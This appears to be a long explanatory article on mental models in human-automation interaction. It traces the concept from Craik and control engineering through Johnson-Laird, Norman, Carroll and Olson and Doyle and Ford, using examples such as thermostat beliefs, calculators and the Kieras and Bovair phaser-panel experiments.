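# Mental models in human-automation interaction

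## What a mental model is and where the idea came from

A mental model is a person's internal representation of how something works. People use mental models to describe a machine or process (the target system), explain what it has just done, predict what it will do next, and choose their actions accordingly. The idea comes from psychology and control engineering. Since the 1980s, researchers have used it to explain why people operate machines well or badly, at first with computers, aircraft and power plants and more recently with AI systems.

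Home heating shows how a wrong mental model can lead to a wrong action. Someone who comes home to a cold house and wants it at 20 degrees may turn the thermostat to 28, expecting the house to warm up faster. This does not work with an ordinary furnace, because the thermostat only switches it on and off in response to temperature, and the furnace runs at one constant rate. A higher setting can make it run longer but no harder. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) calls the mistaken belief the valve theory, because it treats the dial like a tap, and calls the roughly correct one the feedback theory. One man Kempton interviewed in Michigan compared the dial to a gas pedal, with the system putting out more power the further you push it. He described himself as ignorant about thermostats, although he had a complete account of how they worked and habits to match.

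Many people shared his view. In Wales, 62% of the residents of 38 new houses told researchers that a cold house would warm up faster if the dial was turned past its normal setting. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, the share who would turn it too high ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. From these small samples and a dozen informants of his own, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

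The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works but still gives a good deal of sound advice. It implies that a house needs a higher setting in colder weather, which is often true because draughts and uneven heating chill the outlying rooms. It also correctly implies that higher settings burn more fuel, though the reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband thought turning the heat down at night saved nothing. He reasoned from the feedback theory, which is right about the thermostat, but he lacked a theory of heat loss.

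The evidence that these beliefs drive behaviour is weaker than the example's fame suggests. Kempton had two years of automatic recordings from 26 New Jersey townhouses and showed those from two. In one house the setting changed a few times a day, and in the other it changed at nearly every waking hour, as it might if someone were using the thermostat like a valve. But nobody had interviewed those households, and Kempton acknowledged that a family disagreement over the temperature could produce the same pattern. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, calls the constant adjusting extremely expensive in fuel, but Kempton said only that it wastes effort, and that it wastes energy if the occupant forgets to turn the dial back down.

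### Craik's small-scale model

Histories of the concept usually begin with Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist at Cambridge. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) asked how thought can predict events. An engineer, for example, can tell that a bridge will bear a train before the bridge is built. Craik divided this process into three steps. The engineer translates the external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates those back into external events, by building to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

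Machines such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor already did something similar. The predictor used pulleys on levers to add together oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the tide does at a given place. It looked nothing like the sea, but it shared what Craik called the tide's "relation-structure", meaning that it behaved as the tide does in whatever respects are of interest. A user sets the gears to represent the situation, the mechanism moves them to new positions, and the new positions represent an outcome.

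Craik hypothesized that the brain works like this too. The sense organs translate events into patterns of nervous excitation, the patterns excite or inhibit one another, and the result drives the muscles. Shipbuilders test a model hull in a tank before they build a liner because the model is cheaper, quicker and more convenient than the real thing. Similarly, an organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise.

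Craik presented all this as a hypothesis and called the anatomical evidence for it scanty. He also pointed out that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, either because it has properties that the original lacks or because it lacks some that the original has. The valve theory, for example, matches the heating system on fuel use but breaks down on warming speed. Craik, however, was writing about thought in general. He does not use the phrase "mental model" in his chapter or discuss how a layman understands a furnace.

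### From the helmsman to the supervisor

Rouse and Morris (1985) remarked in *On Looking into the Black Box* that engineers studying manual control had been "blithely using the mental models concept for at least twenty years", while cognitive psychology had only recently embraced it. Manual control is the study of how a person continuously steers or regulates something by hand, such as a pilot holding an altitude or a helmsman holding a course. Their timeline agrees with the history in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), which divides the field from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then applied the mathematics of systems engineering to the whole loop of machine and operator, and then turned to computers that help the operator decide.

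The engineers needed a mental model for the second phase. They had equations for the ship and wanted equations for the helmsman, so they could calculate how the two would perform together. A heavy ship keeps turning after the rudder is centered, so a good helmsman centers it early. An equation in which the helmsman reacts only to the current heading will not reproduce this. It also has to represent the helmsman's knowledge of how the ship responds.

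Veldhuyzen and Stassen's 1977 review, which Rouse and Morris summarise, found that engineers used the term "mental model" for knowledge of the system under control, the disturbances likely to act on it, and the criteria and strategies of the task. With this knowledge the operator could estimate quantities that no instrument displayed, choose a strategy and an action, check whether the action had worked, and make sense of surprises. These uses cover practically everything an operator does, but that breadth was no great drawback for the engineers, who treated the mental model as an assumption in a calculation. They assumed a model, computed the steering error it implied, compared this with the error of real operators, and adjusted the model until the two agreed. Rouse and Morris thought it hard to explain much of human behaviour without such a construct. They cited Conant and Ashby, who had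 argued in 1970 that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system.

Meanwhile, automation was changing the operator's job. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the human factors standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. An autopilot meets this definition, and so does a thermostat, since somebody once had to tend the stove.

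Automation of this kind turns a manual controller into a supervisor. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) describes supervisory control as an arrangement in which a computer sits between the operator and the process. The computer runs a fast inner loop in which it measures the process, compares the measurements with its instructions and acts. The human runs a slower outer loop around the computer, which involves planning, giving the computer commands (Sheridan's word is "teach"), monitoring their execution, noticing when the computer has finished or failed, intervening in an emergency and learning from the experience. Modern airliners, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots work more or less like this.

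After this change, the operator relies more on the mental model. A helmsman who misjudges the ship sees the error in its next swing, but a supervisor acts on the process less often and less directly, so a mistaken belief can go uncorrected for longer. The target system now also includes a computer, which may contain an internal model of its own. One common form, which control engineers call an observer or a Kalman filter, is a program that uses equations for the process to estimate quantities it cannot measure directly. Sheridan's diagrams show the operator's mental model and the computer's model side by side, and a single definition covers both: a representation of assertions about the world, within a computer "or (hypothetically) within a human operator". The word "hypothetically" marks a real difference, since an engineer can print out the computer's equations but not the operator's mental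 model.

Sheridan also proposed a way to score how well two such models correspond, or how well one of them corresponds to the truth. If a model assigns a probability to every state the process might be in, a chi-square statistic can add up the discrepancies between those probabilities and the reference ones. The score goes to infinity if the model gives a probability of zero to a state that the reference treats as possible. Sheridan thought this was right, because under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. On this account, an operator who has ruled out a failure altogether could not learn from the instruments that it is happening.

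### Two books with one title

Cognitive psychology took up the idea in earnest in 1983, when, as Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note, two influential books titled *Mental Models* came out. Philip Johnson-Laird wrote one, and Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other, which is about something rather different.

Johnson-Laird studied how people reason from premises to a conclusion. He proposed that they imagine the situation the premises describe and look at what they have imagined. This differed from a common view that the mind applies formal rules, much as a logician does. Liu and Stasko, in *Mental Models, Visual Reasoning and Interaction in Information Visualization*, give an example: if Tom is older than both Kate and Bob, who is older, Kate or Bob?

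On Johnson-Laird's theory the reasoner sets the three people out in a row in the mind, oldest on the left. The premises permit two rows:

- Tom, Kate, Bob
- Tom, Bob, Kate

Tom comes first in both rows, so he must be the oldest. Kate is ahead of Bob in one row and behind him in the other, so the premises don't settle which of them is older. The reasoner can see this by inspecting the rows, without a rule about the logic of "older than". If the second premise had been that Kate is older than Bob, there would have been only one row, and it would have shown the order of all three.

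The theory therefore predicts which problems people will find hard. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) review the evidence in *Reasoning about possibilities* and report that people are faster and more accurate when the premises yield a single model, and that when the premises yield several, they sometimes answer that nothing follows. For example, people conclude that nothing follows from the premises that no beekeeper is an artist and no beekeeper is a chemist. Some models of these premises include artists who are chemists, and others do not. Logic alone cannot predict people's answer, because infinitely many trivial conclusions follow validly from the premises, such as a premise joined to itself.

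The theory also predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the television, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Jane is in fact kneeling by the fire. Asked whether she is looking at the television, most people say yes. But the statement about Mark may be the true one and the statement about Jane false, in which case Jane could be kneeling there without looking at the television. Johnson-Laird and Ragni attribute the error to intuitive models, which represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. They acknowledge that Koralus and Mascarenhas explain the mistake differently, and other psychologists account for everyday reasoning by probabilities instead.

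The models in Gentner and Stevens's collection are different. They are lasting beliefs about heat, electricity and the motion of falling objects, and, in Donald Norman's chapter, about devices such as calculators. McCloskey asked people what path a ball takes when it rolls off a table. Many said that it carries straight on and starts to drop only when its forward motion weakens, a view that Gentner compares to the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls some moments later. McCloskey found similar ideas among fourteenth-century philosophers. He also found that students kept these ideas after physics lessons, because they fitted what they heard in class into the theory they already had.

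A study of electricity by Gentner and Gentner shows that people reason with such models and don't just use them as figures of speech. Some people think of current as water flowing through a pipe, others as a crowd moving through a hall. The water model makes batteries easy to understand, since each is a pump, but resistors are harder to reason about as narrow stretches of pipe. In the crowd model, a resistor is a gate, but a battery has no natural counterpart. If people reason with these models, each group should do better on a different kind of circuit. The study found that those who thought of water predicted the behavior of combinations of batteries more accurately, while those who thought of crowds did better with combinations of resistors.

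Lasting knowledge can be inconsistent. Collins and Gentner found novices who explained a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle evaporating another way, and saw no connection between the two. Gentner adds that people reason mostly about more and less rather than exact quantities, and that they can often "run" a model in the mind to see what a device will do. With a familiar device, they tend to remember the outcome instead of simulating it.

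### Which sense the research on machines uses

Errors have different causes under the two senses of the term. A reasoner who makes a mistake about Jane and the television has left something out of a mental sketch that lasts a few seconds in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A householder who misunderstands the thermostat has plenty of time to think but holds a false belief. More time or a pencil might help the reasoner, but the householder needs to learn how furnaces work.

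Research on people and machines is mostly about errors that come from long-held mental models. Bremer's *When mental models grow (c)old* describes a study by Skrebe and Stumpf in which fourteen people responded to imagined episodes with a smart heating system. In one, the system warmed a room ahead of schedule so that it would be comfortable by the time someone came in. Nine participants tried to lower the target temperature. They were treating the new system like an old one, a mistake that only a model kept for years can cause.

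Yet writers on machines often trace their concept to the other tradition. Bremer says that ergonomics and human-computer interaction adopted mental models from cognitive psychology. *What are mental models?*, a page on a website devoted to Johnson-Laird's theory, describes a single line of descent from Craik to Johnson-Laird's book and then to studies of how to design computer systems that people can easily understand. The dates do not support this, since control engineers had been using the concept since the 1960s and Gentner and Stevens's collection appeared in the same year as Johnson-Laird's book. Johnson-Laird and Ragni themselves call their theory independent of Craik's. They attribute to him the view that reasoning depends on verbal rules, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter in which Craik makes inference the middle step of modelling. They also require more of a model than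 Craik did. They say its structure should correspond as far as possible to that of the situation, whereas Craik accepted pulleys as a model of a tide even though they look nothing like one.

Liu and Stasko are more careful. They credit Craik with the term but observe that Johnson-Laird's notion seems quite different from Norman's. They then try to combine the two for people who work with interactive charts. The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Experiments on artists and beekeepers can support Johnson-Laird's theory of inference without showing that a pilot has a causal model of the autopilot. Doubts about the theory of inference are also not, by themselves, a reason to doubt the valve theory.

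A single act of thought may still involve both kinds of model. Gentner cites experiments by Hegarty and Just and by Schwartz and Black in which people's lasting causal knowledge influenced the temporary representations they formed in speeded tasks. Someone who has believed the valve theory for decades, if asked which of two cold houses will reach 20 degrees first, would presumably form a momentary picture of the house with the higher thermostat setting warming faster.

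## Whose model of what, and whether the term says more than "knowledge"

Even in research on machines, "mental model" can mean the user's beliefs about a device, the designer's account of it, or a researcher's account of the user's beliefs. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter in Gentner and Stevens's collection, Norman distinguishes four things. The target system, t, is the system the person is using or learning to use. A conceptual model, C(t), is a description of that system invented by a teacher, designer, scientist or engineer, and Norman expects it to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user's mental model, M(t), develops through use of the system. It need not be accurate, and usually isn't, but it has to work well enough to get results. C(M(t)) is the researcher's description of the user's mental model.

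Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud, and questioned them afterwards. One of the machines was a simple four-function calculator that stored numbers in several places, called registers. The symbols apply to its CLEAR key as follows:

- t is the calculator itself.
- C(t) is an engineer's description of it, including the fact that it takes two presses of CLEAR to empty all the registers.
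- M(t) is what a user believes. One person thought that "sometimes the second and third clears do these other registers".
- C(M(t)) is what Norman wrote down about that belief after watching and listening.

M(t) and C(M(t)) can easily differ. On another type of calculator, people pressed the ENTER key more often than they needed to, and often remarked while doing it that they knew the presses were excessive. An observer who saw only the key presses would wrongly conclude that they thought the extra presses were necessary. Norman adds that C(M(t)) must describe how the person remembers and reasons as well as what they believe, because two people with the same beliefs about a machine may predict different things if one of them loses track halfway.

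Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, blamed much of the confusion about the term on authors who did not make clear whose model they meant or what it was a model of. Some researchers used the term for their own model of human memory. For example, a psychologist can predict that clerks will have trouble with a reservation system that makes them memorise 100 similar codes, but this prediction comes from the psychologist's model of the clerks, not from the clerks' beliefs about the computer. Carroll and Olson also separated descriptions of what users know from designers' plans for what users should know, and distinguished knowledge of the task, of the interface and of the system's internal workings. Someone can know what a finished letter needs and which keys will produce it without knowing how the program stores the text.

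### Superstition and the CLEAR key

Norman made six general observations, based on the calculators and on his work with text editors, cameras, digital watches and aircraft. Users' models are incomplete, and people have little ability to "run" them in their heads. The models are unstable, because people forget details, especially of machines they haven't used for a while. They have no firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. They are unscientific, in that people keep habits they know are unnecessary. They are also parsimonious, since people will do extra physical work to avoid mental work.

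Several of these showed up when people cleared their calculators. Only the four-function machine needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared the others too, several times. Yet one person who needed to clear the display in the middle of a problem hesitated, unsure whether this would also clear the registers. A woman who described herself as too cautious to use the calculator's memory wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of erasing them by accident.

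Norman thought the repeated clearing was reasonable. Someone who always hits CLEAR several times doesn't have to count the presses or remember which calculator is on the desk, and the habit also guards against slips. So besides beliefs about the machine, M(t) includes beliefs about the user's own limitations and about how far to trust the other beliefs.

These generalisations come from one observer, and some rest on informal observation, but the literature largely supports them. Doyle and Ford (1998), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, reviewed work on mechanical devices, physics, software and health risks, and found reports of errors and omissions in all of these areas. People's models of toxic substances, for example, took little account of the dose. Although researchers agreed about these flaws, they had no agreed definition of a mental model.

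### Only another word for knowledge?

Rouse and Morris had already asked whether the term was worth having. They compared the purposes that control engineers and cognitive scientists gave to mental models, and based their definition on what these had in common. They defined mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and the state it is in, and predict its future states. A householder would use a mental model of the heating to say what the thermostat is for, what it looks like, why the furnace has just come on and when it will go off.

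But they worried that the definition was too broad. If a mental model is whatever a person draws on to do a job, researchers studying mental models can only discover that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They admitted that their definition did not remove this problem, and wrote of the concept's "possibly marginal value". The definition still identified particular kinds of knowledge and what people use them for, which they considered enough to begin an inquiry. However, it did not distinguish between answers that people work out and answers that they remember.

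That matters when someone has memorised a procedure. To print a file on the Michigan Terminal System, a mainframe operating system, many users typed two long commands they had learned by heart, which Carroll and Olson call nearly nonsense. The first formatted the text and sent the result to a temporary file called x, and the second printed x. A user who knows only the commands can still say what they are for and predict that pages will come out of the printer. Rouse and Morris count remembered answers, so by their definition this user has at least part of a mental model.

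By Carroll and Olson's definition, the same user has no mental model. They reserve the term for knowledge of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way, which a person can run with trial inputs before choosing an action. The difference shows when the task changes. Someone who understands that the first command leaves its result in x might guess that a second copy needs only the second command, while someone who has learned the commands by rote has no grounds for that guess.

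A rule of thumb is more flexible than a memorised procedure but may contain just as little about the machine. For example, someone correcting a marked-up manuscript on a computer can reach the next correction with the search function, the page key or the cursor key, and chooses according to how far away it seems. The GOMS theory (goals, operators, methods and selection rules) represents this kind of knowledge. Researchers combine it with standard times for keystrokes and pauses for thought to predict how long a task will take. Carroll and Olson report that the predictions are reasonably accurate, and that the same timings hold for text editors, operating systems and graphics packages.

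For routine tasks, then, researchers can often predict performance without assuming that the user has any idea how the software works. These users know a good deal but need no mental model, so "mental model" in Carroll and Olson's sense clearly isn't a synonym for "knowledge". The concept therefore explains less, and Carroll and Olson give it a role in learning a system, dealing with errors and unfamiliar tasks, and making sense of what the machine has done.

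They describe their mental models as a subset of Rouse and Morris's, leaving out descriptions of purpose and form because they consider them too shallow to help anyone perform a task. This exclusion seems hasty, because the valve theory of the thermostat is partly a mistake about what the dial is for, and people who hold it may set the dial accordingly.

Later writers on computer use did not all adopt the narrower sense. Makri, Blandford and colleagues (2007), in *A Library or Just Another Information Resource*, quote a definition of a mental model from a 1993 paper by Staggers and Norcio, "an internal mental representation created by system users". Almost anything a user knows about a system would fit. Doyle and Ford quote a more demanding phrase from the same paper, "organized structures consisting of objects and their relationships". They cite the paper among studies in which flawed models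 of computers hindered learning. Someone who has learned what each calculator key does, one at a time, may have a mental representation but no organized structure.

### A strict definition and what it leaves out

Doyle and Ford work in system dynamics, where researchers build computer simulations of companies, economies and other systems, often from what the people involved believe about them. They found that some colleagues called mental models deeply ingrained, while others thought they changed during a conversation. Few had tried to divide up the concept, though in 1994 George Richardson and colleagues separated people's models of ends from their models of means. Doyle and Ford proposed restricting "mental model" to one kind of thing and using other names for the rest.

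| A mental model must be | What this leaves out | Doyle and Ford's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively enduring | A structure built for one decision and held briefly in working memory | Dynamic problem representation |
| Accessible to its holder | A similar structure outside conscious awareness | Implicit model |
| Limited in size, but with at least two variables and two causal links | A single causal claim | Assumption or belief |
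| Internal | A diagram of what someone thinks | Cognitive map |
| Made of concepts | A picture in the mind | Mental image |
| About an external system | A person's own attitudes and goals | Attitudes and goals |
| Organised as its holder perceives the system to be | Information with no assumed organisation | Knowledge |

The last row addresses Rouse and Morris's worry that "mental model" may say no more than "knowledge". A researcher who makes no assumption about how a person's information fits together should write "knowledge". A mental model can contain errors, because its structure only has to match the system as the person perceives it.

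But the definition also leaves out some familiar cases. It requires two variables and two links, the minimum for a closed loop. The feedback theory of the thermostat barely meets this requirement, because the room's temperature switches the furnace and the furnace changes the room's temperature. The bare valve theory, that a higher setting makes more heat, is a single causal claim and therefore only a belief. The requirement that a model be accessible is harder to accept. Rouse and Morris cite evidence that people find it harder to put into words the models they use to control a system than those they use to diagnose faults. A helmsman who had an excellent feel for the ship but could not describe it would have only an implicit model, yet control engineers had wanted the concept for just this sort of knowledge.

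Doyle and Ford regarded definitions as useful or not useful rather than true or false. In *Internal representations, external representations and ergonomics* (2009), Miles Richardson (not George Richardson) and Ball use "mental model" for what a person builds in working memory while performing a task. They use "conceptual model" for the person's lasting knowledge of how the system behaves, which is held in long-term memory and used to build the mental model. These definitions are taken from a summary of the paper's closing table in a design researcher's blog post, *A quick acknowledgement of thanks* (2009). Richardson and Ball's mental model is therefore roughly Doyle and Ford's dynamic problem representation, and their conceptual model is roughly Doyle and Ford's mental model. Neither term corresponds to Norman's C(t), which is a description written by a designer or teacher.

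Richardson and Ball's account also includes external representations, such as maps, diagrams and displays, which inform both kinds of internal representation. A paper map is not a mental model under any of these definitions, but people can use one to find their way. Kirsh (2009) points out in *Interaction, External Representations and Sense Making* that they usually have to turn it to match their surroundings first.

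A memorised map is a harder case. It lets a person work out a detour they have never driven, so in a sense they can run it. But it represents a layout without any causes. Rouse and Morris could count it as a description of a system's form, whereas Carroll and Olson require a chain of causes from input to output. Doyle and Ford would call it a mental image if the person remembers it as a picture.

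Some designers also apply the term to diagrams. The blog that carried *A quick acknowledgement of thanks* describes a dispute over Indi Young's 2008 book *Mental Models*, which uses the name for charts in which designers group behaviour they have observed. Another designer, Nathan Kendrick, replied that such a chart was a task model, because someone other than the user had analysed and organised it. He thought a mental model was the user's own "messy, sometimes illogical understanding of how something operates". Young answered that the charts showed how people get something done, and that this was a small extension of the older meaning. In Norman's notation, such a chart could at most be a C(M(t)), and only if it described what people believe about a system as well as what they do.

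### Schema, folk theory and situation awareness

A schema, in Gentner's account, is a general structure of belief. Most people have a schema for calculators in general, which leads them to expect number keys and a display. A mental model is usually about something more specific, such as what the CLEAR key on a particular calculator does to its memory. A script is a schema that summarises the usual order of events and supports few inferences beyond it. The memorised printing commands resemble a script in this respect. But the distinction between schemas and mental models is not sharp. The manual control researchers Jagacinski and Miller defined mental models as special cases of schemas.

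A folk theory, also called a naive theory, covers a wider area than a mental model. Gentner's example is people's everyday beliefs about biology. Doyle and Ford prefer not to call most mental models "theories" because the word suggests more completeness and coherence than these models have. Usage varies even within one author's work. Kempton wrote of theories in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* and, in the same year, of models in *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*.

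Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now and what is about to happen. Air traffic controllers call it the "picture". The picture changes from minute to minute as aircraft move, while the controller's understanding of how aircraft behave stays much the same. People need a mental model to work out the situation from instrument readings, and with a poor model they can misjudge it even when they read the instruments correctly.

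In Gentner's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators saw that the pressure of the cooling water was high and inferred that there was too much of it, so they pumped a large amount out. There was actually dangerously little, and what remained was turning to steam, which raised the pressure. The operators had read the gauge correctly, but their model included only one explanation for the reading. Conversely, an operator with a perfect model who hasn't looked at the gauges for ten minutes may have no idea what the plant is doing.

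### Who decides which model is correct

Norman's scheme has two models of the target system, and one of them is accurate by definition. In *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, Schulz, a media scholar who writes about explainable AI (the effort to make AI systems understandable to people), objects that this favours the people who build the technology. He argues that computer scientists nearly always take the concept of a mental model from two texts, Craik's and Norman's. In Norman's scheme, as Schulz reads it, developers construct both the conceptual model of the system and the model of what users think, so "ultimately the developers decide on the models of the users". He thinks this opens the way to discrimination. It also rules out explanations that users help to shape, because the developers' view has priority from the start.

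Norman, in *Cognitive Engineering*, writes that "the correct conceptual model" can make difficult tasks simple. Designers have mental models too. *Designers' models of the human-computer interface* describes a study that asked human factors specialists, software developers and ordinary users to judge how similar various parts of an interface were. The study compared these groups because people with different models are likely to misunderstand one another.

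Schulz would start instead from Taina Bucher's idea of the algorithmic imaginary, which covers people's ideas about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be, as well as what these ideas make possible. He wants to widen it to include developers' ideas about users and algorithms' predictions about users, without ranking any party's view above another's. So far this is a research programme, which Schulz presents as a starting point.

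The criticism is partly a misreading of Norman. M(t) is the user's own model, and Norman insists that researchers must study users to find out what it is. He separates it from C(M(t)), the researcher's description of it, so that nobody mistakes that description for what the user actually believes. But he does think the user's model should ideally have a direct and simple relationship to the conceptual model, which supports Schulz's view that the designer's account sets the standard.

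The best reply to Schulz, though, is that the scheme also contains t, so anyone can test a model, including the designer's, by comparing its predictions with what the machine does. In home heating, Kempton found that householders' ideas about how houses lose heat differed substantially from the engineering model but had no measurable effect on their behaviour in his sample. A difference from the expert's model is therefore not necessarily a practical problem. The expert's model can also fall short. Revell and Stanton related differences in how long boilers ran to limitations of the feedback theory, which ignores the movement of warm air within a home and how the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures affects heat loss.

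This does not fully answer Schulz's objection. The machine's behaviour can show whether a prediction is right, but someone has to choose which predictions to test, and a designer may not care about the same ones as a householder. The researcher's view also enters into C(M(t)). In a separate chapter, Revell and Stanton use Kempton's thermostat study to illustrate the layers of bias in the methods researchers use to find out what people think.

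## Knowing how a machine works and knowing how to operate it

Kempton's householders heated their homes for years with mistaken ideas about what the furnace was doing. Whether better ideas would have helped them depends partly on the kind of knowledge they lacked. A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model is knowledge of how the system works inside. A driver with a functional model knows that turning the key starts the car. A driver who also has a structural model knows that the battery powers a motor that turns the engine over, and can infer from a click and a dim dashboard that the battery may be flat.

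*Mental models*, a page of UC Irvine course notes, gives the usual advice that functional models are good for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, and that people have difficulty acquiring a structural model from use alone. This suggests that anyone who may have to deal with a fault should learn how the machine works. Researchers have tried such training with a control panel, a simulated welfare programme and an AI writing assistant, with conflicting results.

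### Two ways to know a calculator

Carroll and Olson's *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* summarises a related distinction that Richard Young drew in 1983 between two kinds of knowledge about pocket calculators. The simpler kind is a task-action mapping, which pairs each thing the user wants to do with the keys that do it. To add two numbers, for example, the user keys in the first, presses +, keys in the second and presses =. The other kind is a surrogate, a stand-in that gives the same output as the device for the same input. A user of a basic four-function calculator might picture a clerk who remembers one number and one instruction, and carries out the waiting instruction whenever a new one arrives.

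The difference shows when someone presses 2 + 3 × 4 =. The user may know how to add two numbers and how to multiply two numbers, but neither procedure covers this sequence. With the surrogate, the user can work out the result. When × arrives, the clerk adds 3 to 2 and shows 5. When = arrives, the clerk multiplies 5 by 4 and shows 20. Someone who learned at school that multiplication comes first would expect 14, which some other calculators display.

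A surrogate can give all the right answers by a process quite unlike the machine's own, so it is not necessarily a structural model and cannot explain why the machine behaves as it does. Young found it very difficult to construct an adequate surrogate even for a hand-held calculator, and Carroll and Olson doubt that people have surrogates in their minds.

In a 1981 experiment, Mayer and Bayman asked students who were experienced with calculators to predict what various sequences of keys would do. Some thought the machine calculated the result as soon as they pressed a number key, others when they pressed the next operation key, and others only when they pressed =. Pressing 2 + 3 = gives 5 whichever belief is right, so years of use may not correct the wrong ones.

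### The phaser bank

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, observed that people have strong intuitions both that structural models must be valuable and that they are probably useless, since almost anyone can make a telephone call without knowing how the network connects it. Kieras and Bovair tested this on a device nobody had used before, a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash.

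Twenty people learned to operate the panel by rote. Another twenty first learned a structural model based on *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired the phasers of the Starship Enterprise. Power ran from the ship through an energy booster to a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connected one of these to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button released its energy. Lights showed which components were working and receiving power, but the secondary accumulator had no light. This group had to pass a quiz on the model before continuing. Both groups then received identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

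People with the model learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. In three tests, the last a week later, they carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67%. They were also quicker and took more short cuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately taught some wasteful procedures, such as trying to fire when the lights already showed that the booster was dead. Short cuts were possible on 25% of the trials. The model group took one on 10% of all trials and the rote group on 2%.

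However, the model took 1,141 seconds to learn and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so rote learning took less total training time. The model group was reliably faster only on the first procedure and the two that introduced a failed accumulator. The rote group took two to three times as long to learn to switch to the other accumulator, a remedy that is obvious from the diagram but seems arbitrary without it.

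People in the model group did not draw every conclusion that the model allowed. If the main accumulator's light is on and the phasers still don't fire, the phaser bank must be broken, so trying the secondary accumulator is pointless. About 80% of the model group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. The model group also more often reported that the device could not work when they had not pressed the firing button. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors and 5% of the rote group's. Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model can impair some aspects of performance. They also took the different pattern of errors as evidence that the model group was not simply better motivated.

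They thought the model helped because people could work out the procedures from it. To check this, they gave the panel to ten more people without teaching them any procedures, and asked them to think aloud while they found out how to make the light flash. The five who had learned the model needed an average of 7.4 actions to succeed the first time, against a minimum of seven. Of the other five, four took an average of 26 actions to find a procedure that needs only five. They tried the controls systematically, some of them from left to right, and several suspected the experimenters of tricking them. But the rote group caught up with practice, needing 8.2 actions per situation on their third run through the malfunctions, about as many as the model group on its second.

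The *Star Trek* lesson contained a story, some physics and a wiring diagram, and any of these might have been responsible for its effect. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with thirty people. One group learned a lot of invented physics, including dilithium crystals and collapsing rings that store energy, but not what any of the controls did. Another learned, without the story, which control sat on which path between components with uninformative names such as "pulser". People who knew the paths needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not they had the story. The physics group needed 17.7, and a group with no information needed 24.3. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but with five people in each, only a large difference would have been.

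Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures from the diagram, stored as a set of statements, and general rules about where power flows and how to route it. The program also predicted how long people would pause before each action, based on how much inference the action required, and the pauses in the experiment supported the predictions. So a rather shallow structural model can be enough to operate a device, without knowledge of details such as how an accumulator stores energy.

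Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of how a device works is useful when people have to work out what to do and cannot do so without it. This can happen when the device is new or has broken down, when someone wants an unusual result from it, or when they have forgotten the procedure. Telephone users are seldom in this position. Kieras and Bovair also warned that some systems may be so complex that learning their structure brings no advantage.

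### Running a welfare reform

*Foundations of Mental Model Research* (Richardson, Andersen and colleagues, 1994) was written for system dynamics, a field in which consultants often teach managers the causal structure of whatever they manage. It divides a manager's mental model into three parts. The ends model contains the manager's goals, from immediate to distant. The means model contains the strategies and policy levers the manager believes are available. The means-ends model contains the manager's beliefs about which actions lead to which results. For someone heating a house, the ends might be a warm living room and an affordable bill, and the means a thermostat and a wood stove. The valve theory, which holds that a higher thermostat setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, would belong to the means-ends model.

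The division is useful because people can do badly for different reasons. An experimenter who overlooks the ends model may attribute a poor score to ignorance of the system when the person was pursuing another goal.

Means-ends models range from design logic to operator logic. Design logic is a rich causal picture of the system, including its delays and its feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause. An example would be an account of how job training, welfare caseloads and budgets affect one another over the years. Operator logic consists of the simple rules people use to run the system, such as "spend heavily at first and expect the savings later". Everyone who runs a system has some operator logic, and some people also have design logic. Richardson and colleagues admitted that they could not say exactly how rich a causal picture must be to count as design logic.

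Richardson and colleagues set out two hypotheses about how to improve a manager's performance. According to the design logic hypothesis, managers who learn the true structure of a system will think about it in a more sophisticated way and so manage it better. According to the operator logic hypothesis, people can only manage complex systems by simple associations, so an insight is useless until someone reduces it to a "chunk", a unit small enough to hold in mind as a whole. They drew a cynical conclusion from the second hypothesis: unless discussing feedback loops with clients produces such chunks, it is superstitious behaviour that only raises the clients' confidence in the consultants.

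In their own scheme, design logic affects performance only through operator logic. The phaser experiments fit this well, since the diagram helped people who could turn it into steps. They fit less well with the claim that people cannot manage a system using a causal picture, because ordinary students did so after less than twenty minutes' instruction, at least for a system with a handful of components and no feedback loops.

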